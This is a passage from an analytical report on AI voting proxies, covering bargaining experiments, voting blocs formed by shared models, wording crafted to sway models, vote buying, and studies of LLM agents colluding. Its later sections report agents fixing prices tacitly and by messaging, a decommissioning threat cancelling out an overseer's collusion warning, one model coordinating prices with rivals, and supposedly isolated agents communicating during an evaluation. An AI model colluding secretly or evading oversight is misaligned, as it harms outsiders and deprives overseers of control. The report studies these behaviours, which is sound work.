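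The chip game also leaves out the harm that political deals can do to outsiders. When Ana and Ben trade chips, Carla keeps all of hers, but if they traded votes, they could pass a measure that leaves her worse off. An agent that earns high profits in the chip game could therefore do a lot of harm to outsiders in a legislature.

### Alliances and coalition talks

In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents made laws together, but only for invented cases such as a collision involving a self-driving car. Over five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points and a tie earned 5. The agents could see all earlier votes, and their only goal was to earn points.

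Hota and Jokinen describe the agents as forming alliances and betraying trust, but they infer this from voting patterns, not from any agreements between agents. Agents returned a vote they had received in the previous round 16 per cent of the time in groups of ten different models and 45 per cent of the time in groups of five copies of one model. Part of the difference comes from group size, since agents voting at random would return a vote 10 per cent of the time in a group of ten and 20 per cent in a group of five. The 45 per cent figure still suggests that copies of a model may come to support each other, but it comes from a single run per model and case.

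The alliances were also unstable. In the mixed groups, agents joined or left the winning side from one round to the next 39 per cent of the time. This rate is a poor guide to how proxies with owners would behave, because an agent playing only for points has no reason to stay with allies who share its views.

Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, gave their agents political commitments and simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, with one agent for each of the three parties that formed the government. They considered ordinary chat models too neutral and agreeable to hold a partisan line, so they retrained an open model, Gemma 3, for each party. They first trained it to answer questions in the party's voice, then used pairs of answers to train it to prefer the partisan one to a neutral or opposing one. During the talks, each agent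 could also look up passages in its party's manifesto.

The retraining may well have been necessary, and GPT-4o's concessions in the chip game also suggest this. But Van Mulders and colleagues leave a proper comparison with untrained party agents to future work. Their direct evidence is a remark about early tests of the formateur, the negotiator who leads the talks and drafts the agreement. An untrained model in this role favoured moderate parties even when it had figures on each party's voting power. The main experiment used a model trained for the largest party, N-VA, as formateur.

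The agents negotiated for four rounds on each of 22 policy areas, and the researchers ran the simulation three times. Another AI model traced every measure in the final agreements back to the manifestos. A party earned three points for a measure that survived intact, two if it was weakened, and one if it formed part of a compromise.

| Party | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence |
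|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50% | 40% |
| CD&V | 27% | 32% |
| Open Vld | 23% | 28% |

N-VA, the largest party, had the most influence in every run, but its share of influence was smaller than its share of seats. N-VA was also the formateur, the party that drafts the agreement, so the effect of drafting can't be separated from the effect of its size. The figures also count a minor measure on animal welfare as much as a major one on education.

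More worryingly for package bargaining, about 29 per cent of the measures came from no party's manifesto. Most of these, 22 per cent of the total, weren't in the agents' opening positions either and appeared only during the talks. One was an invented target of spending 1.15 per cent of national income on education. Three quarters of the measures that first appeared during the talks had no counterpart in the real coalition agreement, compared with 54 per cent of all measures. No human expert checked the AI's classifications.

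If proxies agreed on a package like this, over a fifth of it might consist of terms that no owner had asked for. Those terms aren't necessarily mistakes, since negotiators are supposed to come up with new ideas, but owners would need a list of them and the reasons for including them before ratifying the package.

### When one side has the better proxy

In NomicLaw's mixed groups, some models won far more often than others. Over 120 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 times and Llama 2 won 16 times, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won once each. Thirty rounds had no winner, so an even split would have given each model nine wins. Llama 2 won more often than the newer Llama 3, which suggests that an owner couldn't find the most persuasive proxy just by choosing the newest model.

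In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues simulated negotiations over items that the two sides valued differently. Of the nine language model versions tested, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit. A rigid, tough strategy exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. GPT-4o was hard to exploit here but generous in the chip game, so a model's bargaining style probably depends on the game and the instructions. Models made fewer blatant mistakes when the prompt gave more strategic advice.

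Owners who write better instructions may get better deals from the same model. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly. Proxies might therefore widen the gap between skilled and unskilled negotiators, even if every citizen received the same software.

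The agents in NomicLaw and in the simulations by Smithline and colleagues didn't represent real people, so these experiments can't show whether people notice when their proxy does badly. The chip game suggests why they might not. When Ana's proxy gives Ben two blue chips for one green, she sees a profit of 10 cents and has no obvious reason to complain. She would have to know what the chips were worth to Ben to find out that he gained thirteen times as much, and his proxy has good reason not to tell her.

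## Blocs formed by shared models and shared instructions

Proxies can vote as a bloc without exchanging messages. If Ana's and Ben's proxies run on the same language model and neither owner has mentioned reactors, both will probably use the answer that model usually gives about reactors. Proxies on different models can still share a default setting, such as "when unsure, vote for the existing policy". They may also rely on the same summary of a proposal, and will all overlook the cost if the summary omits it.

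Owners can also create a bloc by telling their proxies to copy somebody they trust. If Ana's proxy copies Ben's and Ben's proxy copies Carla's, Carla decides three votes and may not know it.

Mistakes that proxies share do more damage than the same number of separate mistakes, because separate mistakes mostly cancel out. Suppose 496,000 owners want a measure and 504,000 don't, and 1 per cent of the proxies ignore their owners' wishes. If those 10,000 proxies vote at random, about half vote each way, and the measure still fails by nearly 8,000 votes. If they all vote for the measure because they run on a model that favours it, it passes by about 2,000. In both cases, at least 99 per cent of owners get the ballot they wanted.

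### How small a bloc can decide a close vote

If a million people vote on a yes-or-no question and 2,000 of them have proxies that all vote the same way, that bloc's side wins about 98 per cent of the time, assuming each of the other 998,000 votes is like a fair coin toss. The margin among those other votes averages zero, with a standard deviation of √998,000, or about 1,000 votes. The bloc loses only if they oppose it by more than 2,000 votes, or two standard deviations, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. If the 2,000 proxies voted independently, the margin among them would typically be only about 45 votes.

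| Size of bloc among a million voters | Chance that its side wins | Chance that its votes decide the result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 8% |
| 500 | 69% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The coin tosses are unrealistic because voters follow the same news and talk to each other, and few questions divide them exactly in half. If each of the other voters has a 51 per cent chance of opposing the bloc, the margin against it will be about 20,000 votes, and a bloc of 2,000 has practically no chance of overturning it. If every split between 45 and 55 per cent is equally likely, the bloc's side wins about 51 per cent of the time. A small bloc is therefore powerful only on very close questions.

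The square root also matters with more than two options. *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) studies rules such as plurality and Borda, which give an option points for its place on each ballot. If a first place is worth *a* points, a coalition of *n* voters can close a gap of at most *a* × *n* between two options. The scores from N independent voters vary by an amount proportional to √N, so the chance of a gap that small is at most roughly proportional to n/√N. If the coalition grows more slowly than √N, its chance of changing the result shrinks to zero.

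A coalition much larger than √N can still fail. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that it can almost always choose the winner from among options that tie for the highest expected score. But if a single option has the highest expected score, a coalition that remains a tiny share of the electorate is almost always powerless. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) omits the tie condition when it summarises the result, which makes small blocs sound more dangerous than they are.

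Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extended the √N threshold to a family that includes nearly every common voting rule, so switching rules probably wouldn't remove it. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, found that a coalition's chance of being able to change the result rises smoothly as the coalition grows from a small fraction of √N to a large multiple of it, so no particular size separates harmless blocs from dangerous ones. As a share of the electorate, the threshold falls from 0.1 per cent of a million voters to 0.01 per cent of 100 million.

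Sharing a program also makes strategic voting more valuable. In the city-wide vote where every split between 45 and 55 per cent was equally likely, Nadia gained half a cent on average when her proxy alone switched from the garden to the shed. If 2,000 garden supporters have the same program and the same poll, their proxies will all switch, without anyone proposing it or promising anything. This raises the shed's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth $10 to each owner who values the shed $1,000 more than the playground.

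A popular model could produce much larger blocs. If 300,000 of a million proxies always voted together, more than 71 per cent of the other voters would have to vote against them to outvote them. But owners give their proxies different information and instructions, so the size of the bloc depends on how much the model's own tendencies still affect how the proxies vote.

### How much alike language models write and vote

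Habermolt, where agents write opinions for their users, offers some evidence. Low and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how alike the opinions within each deliberation were. Software represents each text's meaning as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and two texts score close to 1 if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

| How the opinion came about | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
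|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agent wrote it from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| An agent hosted elsewhere wrote it | 0.747 | 107 |
| The agent first interviewed the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had notes about their users that the researchers considered substantial, which meant at least 200 characters, or a couple of sentences. Agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly closer to everyone else's.

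Low and colleagues suspect that language models in general converge on these topics, and that the sameness doesn't come from one model's habits, because the agents hosted elsewhere were no more varied even though they presumably ran on a wider range of models. That is plausible, but they had to guess which models those agents used. The interview figure is based on only 33 opinions, and people willing to sit through an interview may hold more unusual views. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar votes, since two opinions with the same opening can reach opposite conclusions.

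*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared the votes of 180 students on 24 possible city projects in Zurich with 180 ballots each from GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, both long since superseded. When the students could approve as many projects as they liked, they approved anywhere from 2 to all 24, with a median of 10. GPT-4's ballots clustered around 5 and LLaMA-2's around 7. When it wasn't given a description of the individual voter, GPT-4 also strongly favoured transport projects, a preference the students didn't share.

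Giving GPT-4 descriptions based on the students' survey answers raised the average overlap between its ballot and the matching student's from 0.18 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical ballots. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, also made the ballots more varied. Going from 1 to 1.5 increased the average difference between GPT-4's ballots from 0.44 to 0.67 and barely changed how well the overall ranking matched the students'. This random variation can break up a bloc, but it doesn't make any proxy better at representing its owner.

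Reversing the order of the projects on the ballot also substantially changed LLaMA-2's overall ranking of them, even though each agent gave convincing reasons for its choices. Someone who read only one agent's reasons could not have noticed this effect.

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; published in EPJ Data Science in February 2026) tested newer models on a much larger scale. It simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections, using survey answers from real people. In US presidential elections, the models' choices matched the voters' 84.5 per cent of the time. In a vote on how the Swiss town of Aarau should spend part of its budget, where voters had many projects to choose from, the match was only about 6 per cent.

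In the US elections, left-wing voters were more likely to get a matching ballot, and white voters were more likely to get a mismatched one. Errors that fall mainly on particular groups don't cancel out as random errors do.

In Aarau, the simulation was much more accurate for the town as a whole than for individual voters. Under two proportional rules, the simulated and real results matched about 70 per cent of the time. One of them, the method of equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds projects whose supporters can jointly pay for them. Majumdar and colleagues explain that cheap projects need few supporters under this rule, so they keep winning even when many ballots change. The town can therefore get roughly the right result even when most ballots misrepresent their owners.

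They also tested AI representatives as replacements for people likely to abstain. In one test, 126 of Aarau's 252 voters counted as likely abstainers because of low political engagement. Their absence changed the result, and adding representatives for 94 of them restored much of it. The representatives restored more when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced randomly chosen voters. This supports using proxies, because a proxy with somewhat stereotyped views may still represent its owner better than no vote does.

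Llama3-8B kept choosing from a small set of projects, so its choices looked more consistent than other models' when the researchers changed the type of ballot. A company that selected its model for consistency might therefore pick the one most likely to create a bloc.

Spreading owners across several companies' models helps only if those models make different mistakes. Say each of three models has a 10 per cent chance of misreading a proposal. If their errors are independent, all three will misread the same proposal about once in 1,000 votes. If they have learned to make the same mistakes from similar training data, it could happen once in ten. The trustee experiment by Fulay, Zhu and colleagues gives some reason for concern. All four models, from two companies, moved towards their own opinions when they were asked to judge what was good for a person in the long term.

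### Proposals written for the models

If a few models decide most of the votes, campaigners have good reason to write for the models instead of the public. In Free Systems, a political scientist imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80 per cent of the votes that shareholders delegate. An activist would find out which wording each system responds to and write her proposal accordingly, instead of trying to persuade millions of shareholders. This is plausible because, in his own experiment, he could flip his AI delegate's vote by altering a proposal's text.

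He also imagines a Californian election in 2028 in which 40 per cent of voters use some form of AI assistance. The sponsors of a housing measure test its wording on the major models and add phrases that lead the models to classify it as pro-housing. The sponsors may not need to mislead anyone, because each phrase could be true even if they added it only for its effect on the models.

Campaigners have long tested slogans on focus groups, but they can test 10,000 versions of a text on a model overnight, and a version that works on one copy will probably work on the others. The wording can win a majority even if its effect on each owner's proxy is small. If three systems cast 80 per cent of the votes, a new wording can raise a proposal's support from 47 to 51 per cent of all voters by changing the votes of only one in twenty of the proxies on those systems.

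Free Systems recommends warning users when a small change in wording would flip the AI's recommendation. This would help owners who read the warnings. It would help more if the provider also published how many of its proxies were this sensitive to wording, because other voters have an interest in knowing when a result depended on it.

### Measuring how concentrated the votes are

Counting owners or companies can't show how many independent voices a system has. Austgen and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, proposed a measure called voting-bloc entropy for the online organisations that vote with tokens. It groups voters whose interests point the same way across a set of votes and then measures how evenly the voting power is spread among the groups. In a simple version, which Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, use for most of their proofs, only the largest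 bloc matters. If it holds a share *s* of the votes, the entropy is

−log₂ s.

Ten owners with one vote each could produce any of these values:

| How the ten proxies vote | Share of the largest bloc | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 10% | 3.32 |
| Six together, four independently | 60% | 0.74 |
| All together | 100% | 0 |

The entropy falls by 1 whenever the largest bloc doubles its share. A measure based only on who owns the votes would give 3.32 in every row.

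Under this framework, proxies might also spread power more widely in some cases. Fábrega and colleagues treat people who never vote as one big bloc, which they call the inactivity whale, and argue that delegation can break it up. Suppose 60 of 100 voters never vote and the other 40 vote independently, which gives an entropy of 0.74. If the 60 get proxies from three providers, 20 from each, and the three groups vote differently, the entropy rises to 2.32. But if all 60 use the same provider and their proxies vote alike, the entropy stays at 0.74, even though the 60 have gone from never voting to deciding every vote. Because the measure doesn't reflect that change, anyone using it should also report turnout.

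Owners' true interests are hidden, so researchers have to infer the blocs from voting records. Fábrega and colleagues tested this on Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange whose token holders vote on proposals twice. The average entropy was 0.78 in the preliminary votes and 0.66 in the final ones, which correspond to largest blocs of about 58 and 63 per cent. They count this as a success for the measure, because the preliminary round is meant to build agreement. But the result also shows a weakness, since the measure can't distinguish people who have persuaded each other from people under someone's control.

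The method of grouping also affects the entropy. To compare 34 organisations, Fábrega and colleagues sorted the voters in each into three groups. With three groups, the entropy can't exceed 1.58, even if thousands of people vote independently. The figures can show whether an organisation is becoming more concentrated, but not how many independent voters it has.

For proxies, it would be more useful to compare the largest bloc among them with the largest like-minded group among their owners. If interviews with a sample of owners found that the largest group was 40 per cent (an entropy of 1.32), but the largest bloc among their proxies was 60 per cent (an entropy of 0.74), the difference would probably come from the software.

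### Parties and endorsements

Defenders of proxies can reply that voting blocs already exist. Many people vote as their party, union or newspaper recommends, often without reading the proposal. Shareholders also follow recommendations, and Free Systems reports that ISS and Glass Lewis control more than 90 per cent of the market for voting advice. Proxies might break up some of these blocs, because a proxy can support one party's tax plan and another's farm policy for an owner who would otherwise follow a single party on both.

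Voting together isn't wrong in itself, as the reply says, but party supporters know which party they follow and can leave it when it disappoints them. An owner whose proxy shares a default with a million others usually hasn't chosen that default and may never find out about it. Rival parties also have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, while two AI companies whose models make the same mistake may never discover it.

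An existing bloc can also survive when funds replace their proxy adviser with an AI model. Free Systems gave a model ISS's principles and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, the model agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of them. A fund that replaced ISS with such a model would still vote with ISS's followers nearly every time.

Telling a proxy to copy a particular person is the closest equivalent to following an endorsement, and there is little reason to forbid it. The owner should be able to see whom the proxy ends up copying, including any chain like the one from Ana through Ben to Carla, and how many other proxies do the same. Secret ballots would make such copying harder. Fábrega and colleagues favour them because people who can see how influential members vote tend to vote the same way. But secret ballots would not stop proxies that share a model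 from voting alike.

For those proxies, the provider could interview a random sample of owners before an important vote and compare their answers with the ballots their proxies were about to cast. With 1,000 owners, it would usually detect a shift in support of more than about four percentage points, which is enough to reverse the result of many votes. It would still miss a bloc of 2,000 proxies in a million.

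## Collusion, vote buying and binding deals between proxies

A secret ballot makes votes hard to sell. If somebody pays Ana $50 to vote for the playground, she can take the money, vote for the shed and claim she kept her promise. A buyer who knows this has little reason to pay her. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) adds that vote buying is usually a crime and that the seller can't be sure the buyer will pay.

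Proxies weaken this protection because owners need to see how their proxies voted in order to catch mistakes. If the log from Ana's proxy would convince anyone who read it, she can also show it to a buyer. A buyer who can inspect the proxy's code doesn't need the log, because he can pay her to install a program that is certain to vote his way. Some computer chips already support this through remote attestation, which lets one computer prove to another what program it is running.

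### Deals that enforce themselves

Verification also makes honest promises more reliable. In the vote trade between Ana and Ben, each gained 5 from their own bill and lost 1 from the other's, while Carla opposed both bills. Each bill needed both Ana's and Ben's votes. Suppose their proxies have promised to trade, but must vote at the same moment without seeing each other's ballots:

| | Ben's proxy keeps the deal | Ben's proxy breaks it |
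|---|---|---|
| Ana's proxy keeps the deal | Ana 4, Ben 4 | Ana −1, Ben 5 |
| Ana's proxy breaks it | Ana 5, Ben −1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

The deal is a prisoner's dilemma. Ana gets 1 more if her proxy breaks it, whatever Ben's proxy does, and the same is true for Ben. So two self-interested proxies both break the deal, and both owners get nothing.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that the problem disappears if each side submits a program that can read the other side's program before it acts. Ana's proxy could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, vote for the partner's bill. Otherwise, vote against it." If Ben's proxy submits the same text, both bills pass. If it submits anything else, Ana's program votes against Ben's bill, and he gets at most 0 instead of 4. Neither side can gain by changing its program alone, so the two identical programs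 form a program equilibrium. The deal holds without a court or the prospect of future dealings to enforce it.

Tennenholtz also proved that larger groups can use such programs to sustain any result that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold them down to. If Carla's proxy joins in, the other two owners could hold Ana or Ben down to −1 and Carla to −2. Every combination of the two bills gives each owner at least that much, so even passing Ana's bill alone, which leaves Ben and Carla each worse off by 1, can be a program equilibrium. Readable programs therefore make deals dependable, but the deals may still be unfair or inefficient.

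A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is also fragile, since one extra space in Ben's version would break the deal. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers equilibria that rely on exact copies unlikely in practice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run the other side's program to see what it does, so two programs that behave alike get the same treatment. Two programs that simulate each other could keep doing so forever, but they will stop if each has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead have programs look for mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour.

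A proxy that runs on a large language model is much harder to read than these short programs, and nobody can prove how it will vote by inspecting its billions of parameters. But the proxy could hand its ballot to a short program that carries out the deal, as in Lavi's proposal for smart contracts. The deal would then be binding unless Ana could cancel the ballot by voting again herself.

### Buying votes with software

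The same tools can enforce the sale of votes. In organisations that vote with tokens, a public smart contract can take temporary control of a voter's tokens, vote as the buyer wants and return them with a payment. The buyer and seller don't have to trust each other, but outsiders can usually see how many votes the buyer bought through the contract. Hacking Distributed published a working example aimed at CarbonVote, a system for measuring opinion among Ethereum's users.

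A "dark DAO" is a vote-buying cartel that hides how many voters have joined, possibly even from the person who set it up. It uses attestation to prove to the buyer that sellers are running the agreed voting program, and to prove to sellers that the buyer's program will pay. It can wait until it controls enough votes to win, so failed attempts may leave no trace. Its operator could also buy votes for the side they oppose, then reveal the scheme to discredit the result.

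Hacking Distributed acknowledged practical obstacles to dark DAOs, including security flaws in the chips and the need for a licence from their maker. Open vote buying has meanwhile become a business. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* examines platforms that enable it, such as LobbyFi and Event Horizon, and discusses some purchases with altruistic aims.

Votes in a mass election can be very cheap to buy. In the earlier example of a city-wide vote among a million people, every split between 45 and 55 per cent is equally likely. A shed supporter who values the shed $1,000 more than the playground loses about one cent on average by selling their vote to the playground's side, because one vote so rarely changes the result. But if a buyer pays 20,000 such supporters ten cents each, he spends $2,000, moves the margin by 40,000 votes and lowers the shed's chance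 of winning by about 20 percentage points. That costs each seller about $200 on average, of which only about one cent comes from their own vote.

A proxy that considered only its owner's expected gain would take the ten cents. Hacking Distributed also points out that people who don't normally vote are ideal sellers, and proxies would give many such people a ballot that somebody could buy.

### Voting without a receipt

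Cryptographers noticed long ago that electronic voting could make votes easier to sell. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra objected that existing systems gave voters a receipt proving how they had voted. They defined receipt-free voting, in which voters cannot prove how they voted. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson then showed that a buyer or bully can sometimes control a voter even without a receipt, for example by demanding the secret key used to cast a ballot.

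Their system lets voters answer such a demand with a fake key. A ballot cast with it looks normal to the buyer, but the system secretly does not count it. An owner could give the buyer's program a fake key and her own proxy the real one.

The defence depends on how voters get their keys. If they create keys on their own devices, a buyer can require them to do so inside a program he has checked, so he knows the key is real. Hacking Distributed concludes that blockchains open to anonymous users can't prevent vote buying, because they have no trusted authority to issue keys. A state with a register of citizens could issue them, but it should give them to the voters rather than directly to the companies that run the proxies, because a company that held the only real keys could sell the votes itself.

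Owners would still need to check how their proxies voted. One solution is to give each owner a voting record that she could easily have forged. She would believe the record because she knows where it came from, but a vote buyer would have no reason to. This would make votes harder to sell, but it would also hinder honest vote trades.

Receipt-free voting doesn't prevent every kind of bribe. A buyer may be able to pay people to abstain if the system reveals who has voted. He can also promise every owner $10 if a measure passes, without checking any individual ballot. That promise could easily change the result on a committee of five, but in a city of a million it gives an owner almost no reason to change her vote, because she will probably get the same payment either way.

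### Do language models collude without instructions?

The best evidence comes from simulated markets, where researchers can measure how far prices rise above the competitive level. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but each saw both prices after every period. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest that they cooperate.

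The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The first prompt, which repeated the importance of profit, brought the firms close to monopoly profits. The second, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly, so the behaviour has persisted through two years of progress in the models.

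The agents kept prices high partly because they expected retaliation. When Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. An owner couldn't discover this tendency just by asking, since ChatGPT said in 2024 that it would not lead a seller into collusion.

Silent cooperation of this kind seems to work best in small, uniform groups. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested agents built on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each arrangement:

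| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

If five sellers struggle to keep prices up, a million proxies are unlikely to reach an unspoken agreement by watching each other's votes. Secret ballots would make this even harder, because agents couldn't see who had defected and punish them. Using models of different sizes offers less protection. When Keppo and colleagues paired a large model with a smaller one, prices still rose by 21 per cent, with the larger model acting as leader.

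Proxies could also make explicit agreements by messaging each other. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated auctions with three buyers, three sellers and an optional message channel. The prompts told agents to maximise profit over eight rounds and did not suggest how to use the channel. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns to win the best trades. Another model, o3, read the logs and scored the agents' conduct for illegality. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39 per cent and Claude Opus 4 at 36 per cent.

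These percentages are rough because they depend on the judgement of one model, which was also among the 13 tested. The prompts described each agent as a mere "execution algorithm" and said another system handled risk checks, which may have discouraged the agents from thinking about the law. But the messages leave little doubt that agents tried to fix prices. When sellers couldn't write to each other, some arranged prices with buyers instead.

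AI agents that try to collude don't always succeed. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) ran 30-round markets with five buyers and five sellers, where the competitive price was $90. GPT-4.1 sellers who could message each other traded at a higher average price than sellers who couldn't ($90.52 against $87.71), but they earned less in total (about $451 against $613). The results varied too much between sessions to be sure of the difference in earnings.

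Pressure to perform had a larger effect on prices:

| Instructions to sellers who could exchange messages | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | $90.52 |
| Warning that an overseer is checking for collusion | $86.24 |
| Threat to decommission agents with poor profit margins | $96.26 |
| Both the warning and the threat | $96.16 |

The warning alone lowered prices, but it made almost no difference once the agents were under pressure. If voting proxies respond the same way, an owner who demands victory by any means could cancel out the maker's warning against collusion.

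A direct instruction not to collude may work better. Using GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that two patient agents priced 57 per cent above the competitive level without this instruction and 29 per cent below it with the instruction. They caution that firms may have no incentive to give it and that regulators couldn't easily verify it. The agents also overcorrected, charging less than independent sellers would have in their own interest. Voting proxies given a similar instruction might reject harmless alliances along with corrupt ones.

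Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had one AI repeatedly revise the strategic guidance shared by agents in simulated two-seller markets. The agents became better at silent collusion, including in markets they hadn't encountered during the revisions. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a voting proxy's instructions to win more votes might encourage collusion by accident in the same way.

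*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business and later wrote, "my pricing coordination worked". In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated and acted together during an OpenAI evaluation.

None of these experiments involved votes. Collusion in an election would also be harder to measure, because votes have no equivalent of the competitive price. If 10,000 proxies suddenly support a new road, they may have made a secret deal, or their owners may want the road.

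### When a coalition becomes collusion

Agrawal and colleagues define collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party". *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) counts any undesired cooperation between AI agents as collusion. This broader definition doesn't work well for politics, where a governing party will consider any alliance against it undesirable. Harm to outsiders isn't enough to make cooperation collusive either, because almost every winning majority leaves somebody worse off.

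Party whips press their party's legislators to vote together, and the party may reward loyal members with better jobs. This practice is defensible mainly because it happens in the open. Voters know which party they elected and can vote it out if they dislike how its members behave. A secret offer of a job in return for one vote would be a bribe, even if the legislator voted the same way.

A union that recommends how its members should vote may also cost other people money, for instance by winning higher wages that raise prices. It is still an ordinary coalition, because members know about the recommendation and can ignore it, protected by the secret ballot.

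Tenants may have a good reason to hide their agreement. Suppose a landlord's company holds 40 per cent of the votes in a housing association, and the tenants agree to vote together for repairs. If the company can refuse to renew their leases, secrecy protects them from retaliation. They could still announce to the other members that a pact exists and how many votes it covers, without naming anyone.

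The same pact would be objectionable if the tenants' proxies had made it without permission, because even if the tenants all wanted the repairs, they might not want to risk losing their homes over them. If a builder instead paid tenants to vote for repairs, his money would give him influence over the building, whether or not the tenants thought the work was worth doing. In its decision on vote swapping, the Ninth Circuit similarly distinguished exchanging political support from selling it.

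Collusion is best understood as a concealed or forbidden agreement to vote together at the expense of people outside it. Concealment is most serious when it keeps owners from learning what their proxies have agreed to, or opponents from organising a response. An authority has good reason to forbid an agreement that involves payment or lacks the owners' consent, even if everyone can see it. An open vote trade isn't collusion if the owners have agreed to it, although it can still do a lot of harm. Proxies that vote alike only because they share a model aren't colluding either.

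Some voting systems need especially strict rules. Under quadratic voting, for instance, each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last, and people can avoid the rising price by secretly spreading their votes across several accounts or allies.

An authority that enforces such rules shouldn't rely on proving what an AI intended. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* notes that attributing intent to an AI agent may be impossible, and that agents may communicate in ways people don't recognise. The authority could instead ask whether the proxies disclosed their agreement and had their owners' permission. It would then not need to prove intent, but it could still miss agreements made through communication it doesn't recognise.

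### Why banning coordination can make results worse

When voters don't coordinate, plurality voting can elect the option that most people like least, as it did with the playground in the city-wide vote. The garden and shed supporters could have prevented this by agreeing to vote for the shed.

Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, studied which options can win when voters can agree to change their ballots together. In a strong equilibrium, no group of voters can do this and get a result that every member prefers. They proved that under many rules, including plurality and the single transferable vote with fixed tie-breaking, the winners in strong equilibria are the generalised Condorcet winners. An option is a generalised Condorcet winner if there is no other option that a sufficiently large group of voters all prefer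 to it. Under rules that always elect an option ranked first on a majority of ballots, these are the ordinary Condorcet winners.

Under plurality, leaving ties aside, if the current winner isn't a Condorcet winner, a majority prefers some other option and can elect it by all marking it, so the current result isn't stable. If there is a Condorcet winner, everyone marking it is stable. Any group that prefers another option is a minority, so the Condorcet winner would keep a majority even if the whole group switched its votes.

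The benefit depends on every group being able to coordinate. Suppose 40 per cent of voters want the shed most, 35 per cent the playground and 25 per cent the garden. The playground supporters prefer the shed to the garden. The garden supporters are split, with 13 per cent of all voters ranking the garden first and the playground second, and 12 per cent ranking the garden first and the shed second. The shed is the Condorcet winner, because it beats the playground by 52 to 48 and the garden by 75 to 25.

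| Who coordinates | Shed | Playground | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Only garden supporters who prefer the playground to the shed | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Both groups of garden supporters | 52% | 48% | 0% |

If only the first group coordinates, the playground wins against the wishes of a majority. A ban on coordination would prevent this if everyone obeyed it, but if only honest voters did, the first group could break the ban and be the only one coordinating. Requiring groups to disclose their agreements before the vote gives other voters a chance to respond, as long as those voters' proxies are also allowed to coordinate.

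Open coordination can't settle every question. When there is no Condorcet winner, as when three owners divide 100 hours of a superintelligence's time, some majority always has a reason to form a new coalition. A Condorcet winner can also be a bad choice if it slightly benefits a narrow majority and seriously harms everyone else. These problems are reasons to change the voting rule or protect minorities, and banning proxies from talking to each other would do neither.

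Binding deals are harder to justify than open ones, because the stability result assumes that voters can leave one alliance and join another. Suppose the second group's proxies had committed their votes to the garden through a program they couldn't cancel. Even if they learned of the first group's plan a week before the vote, they couldn't stop the playground from winning.

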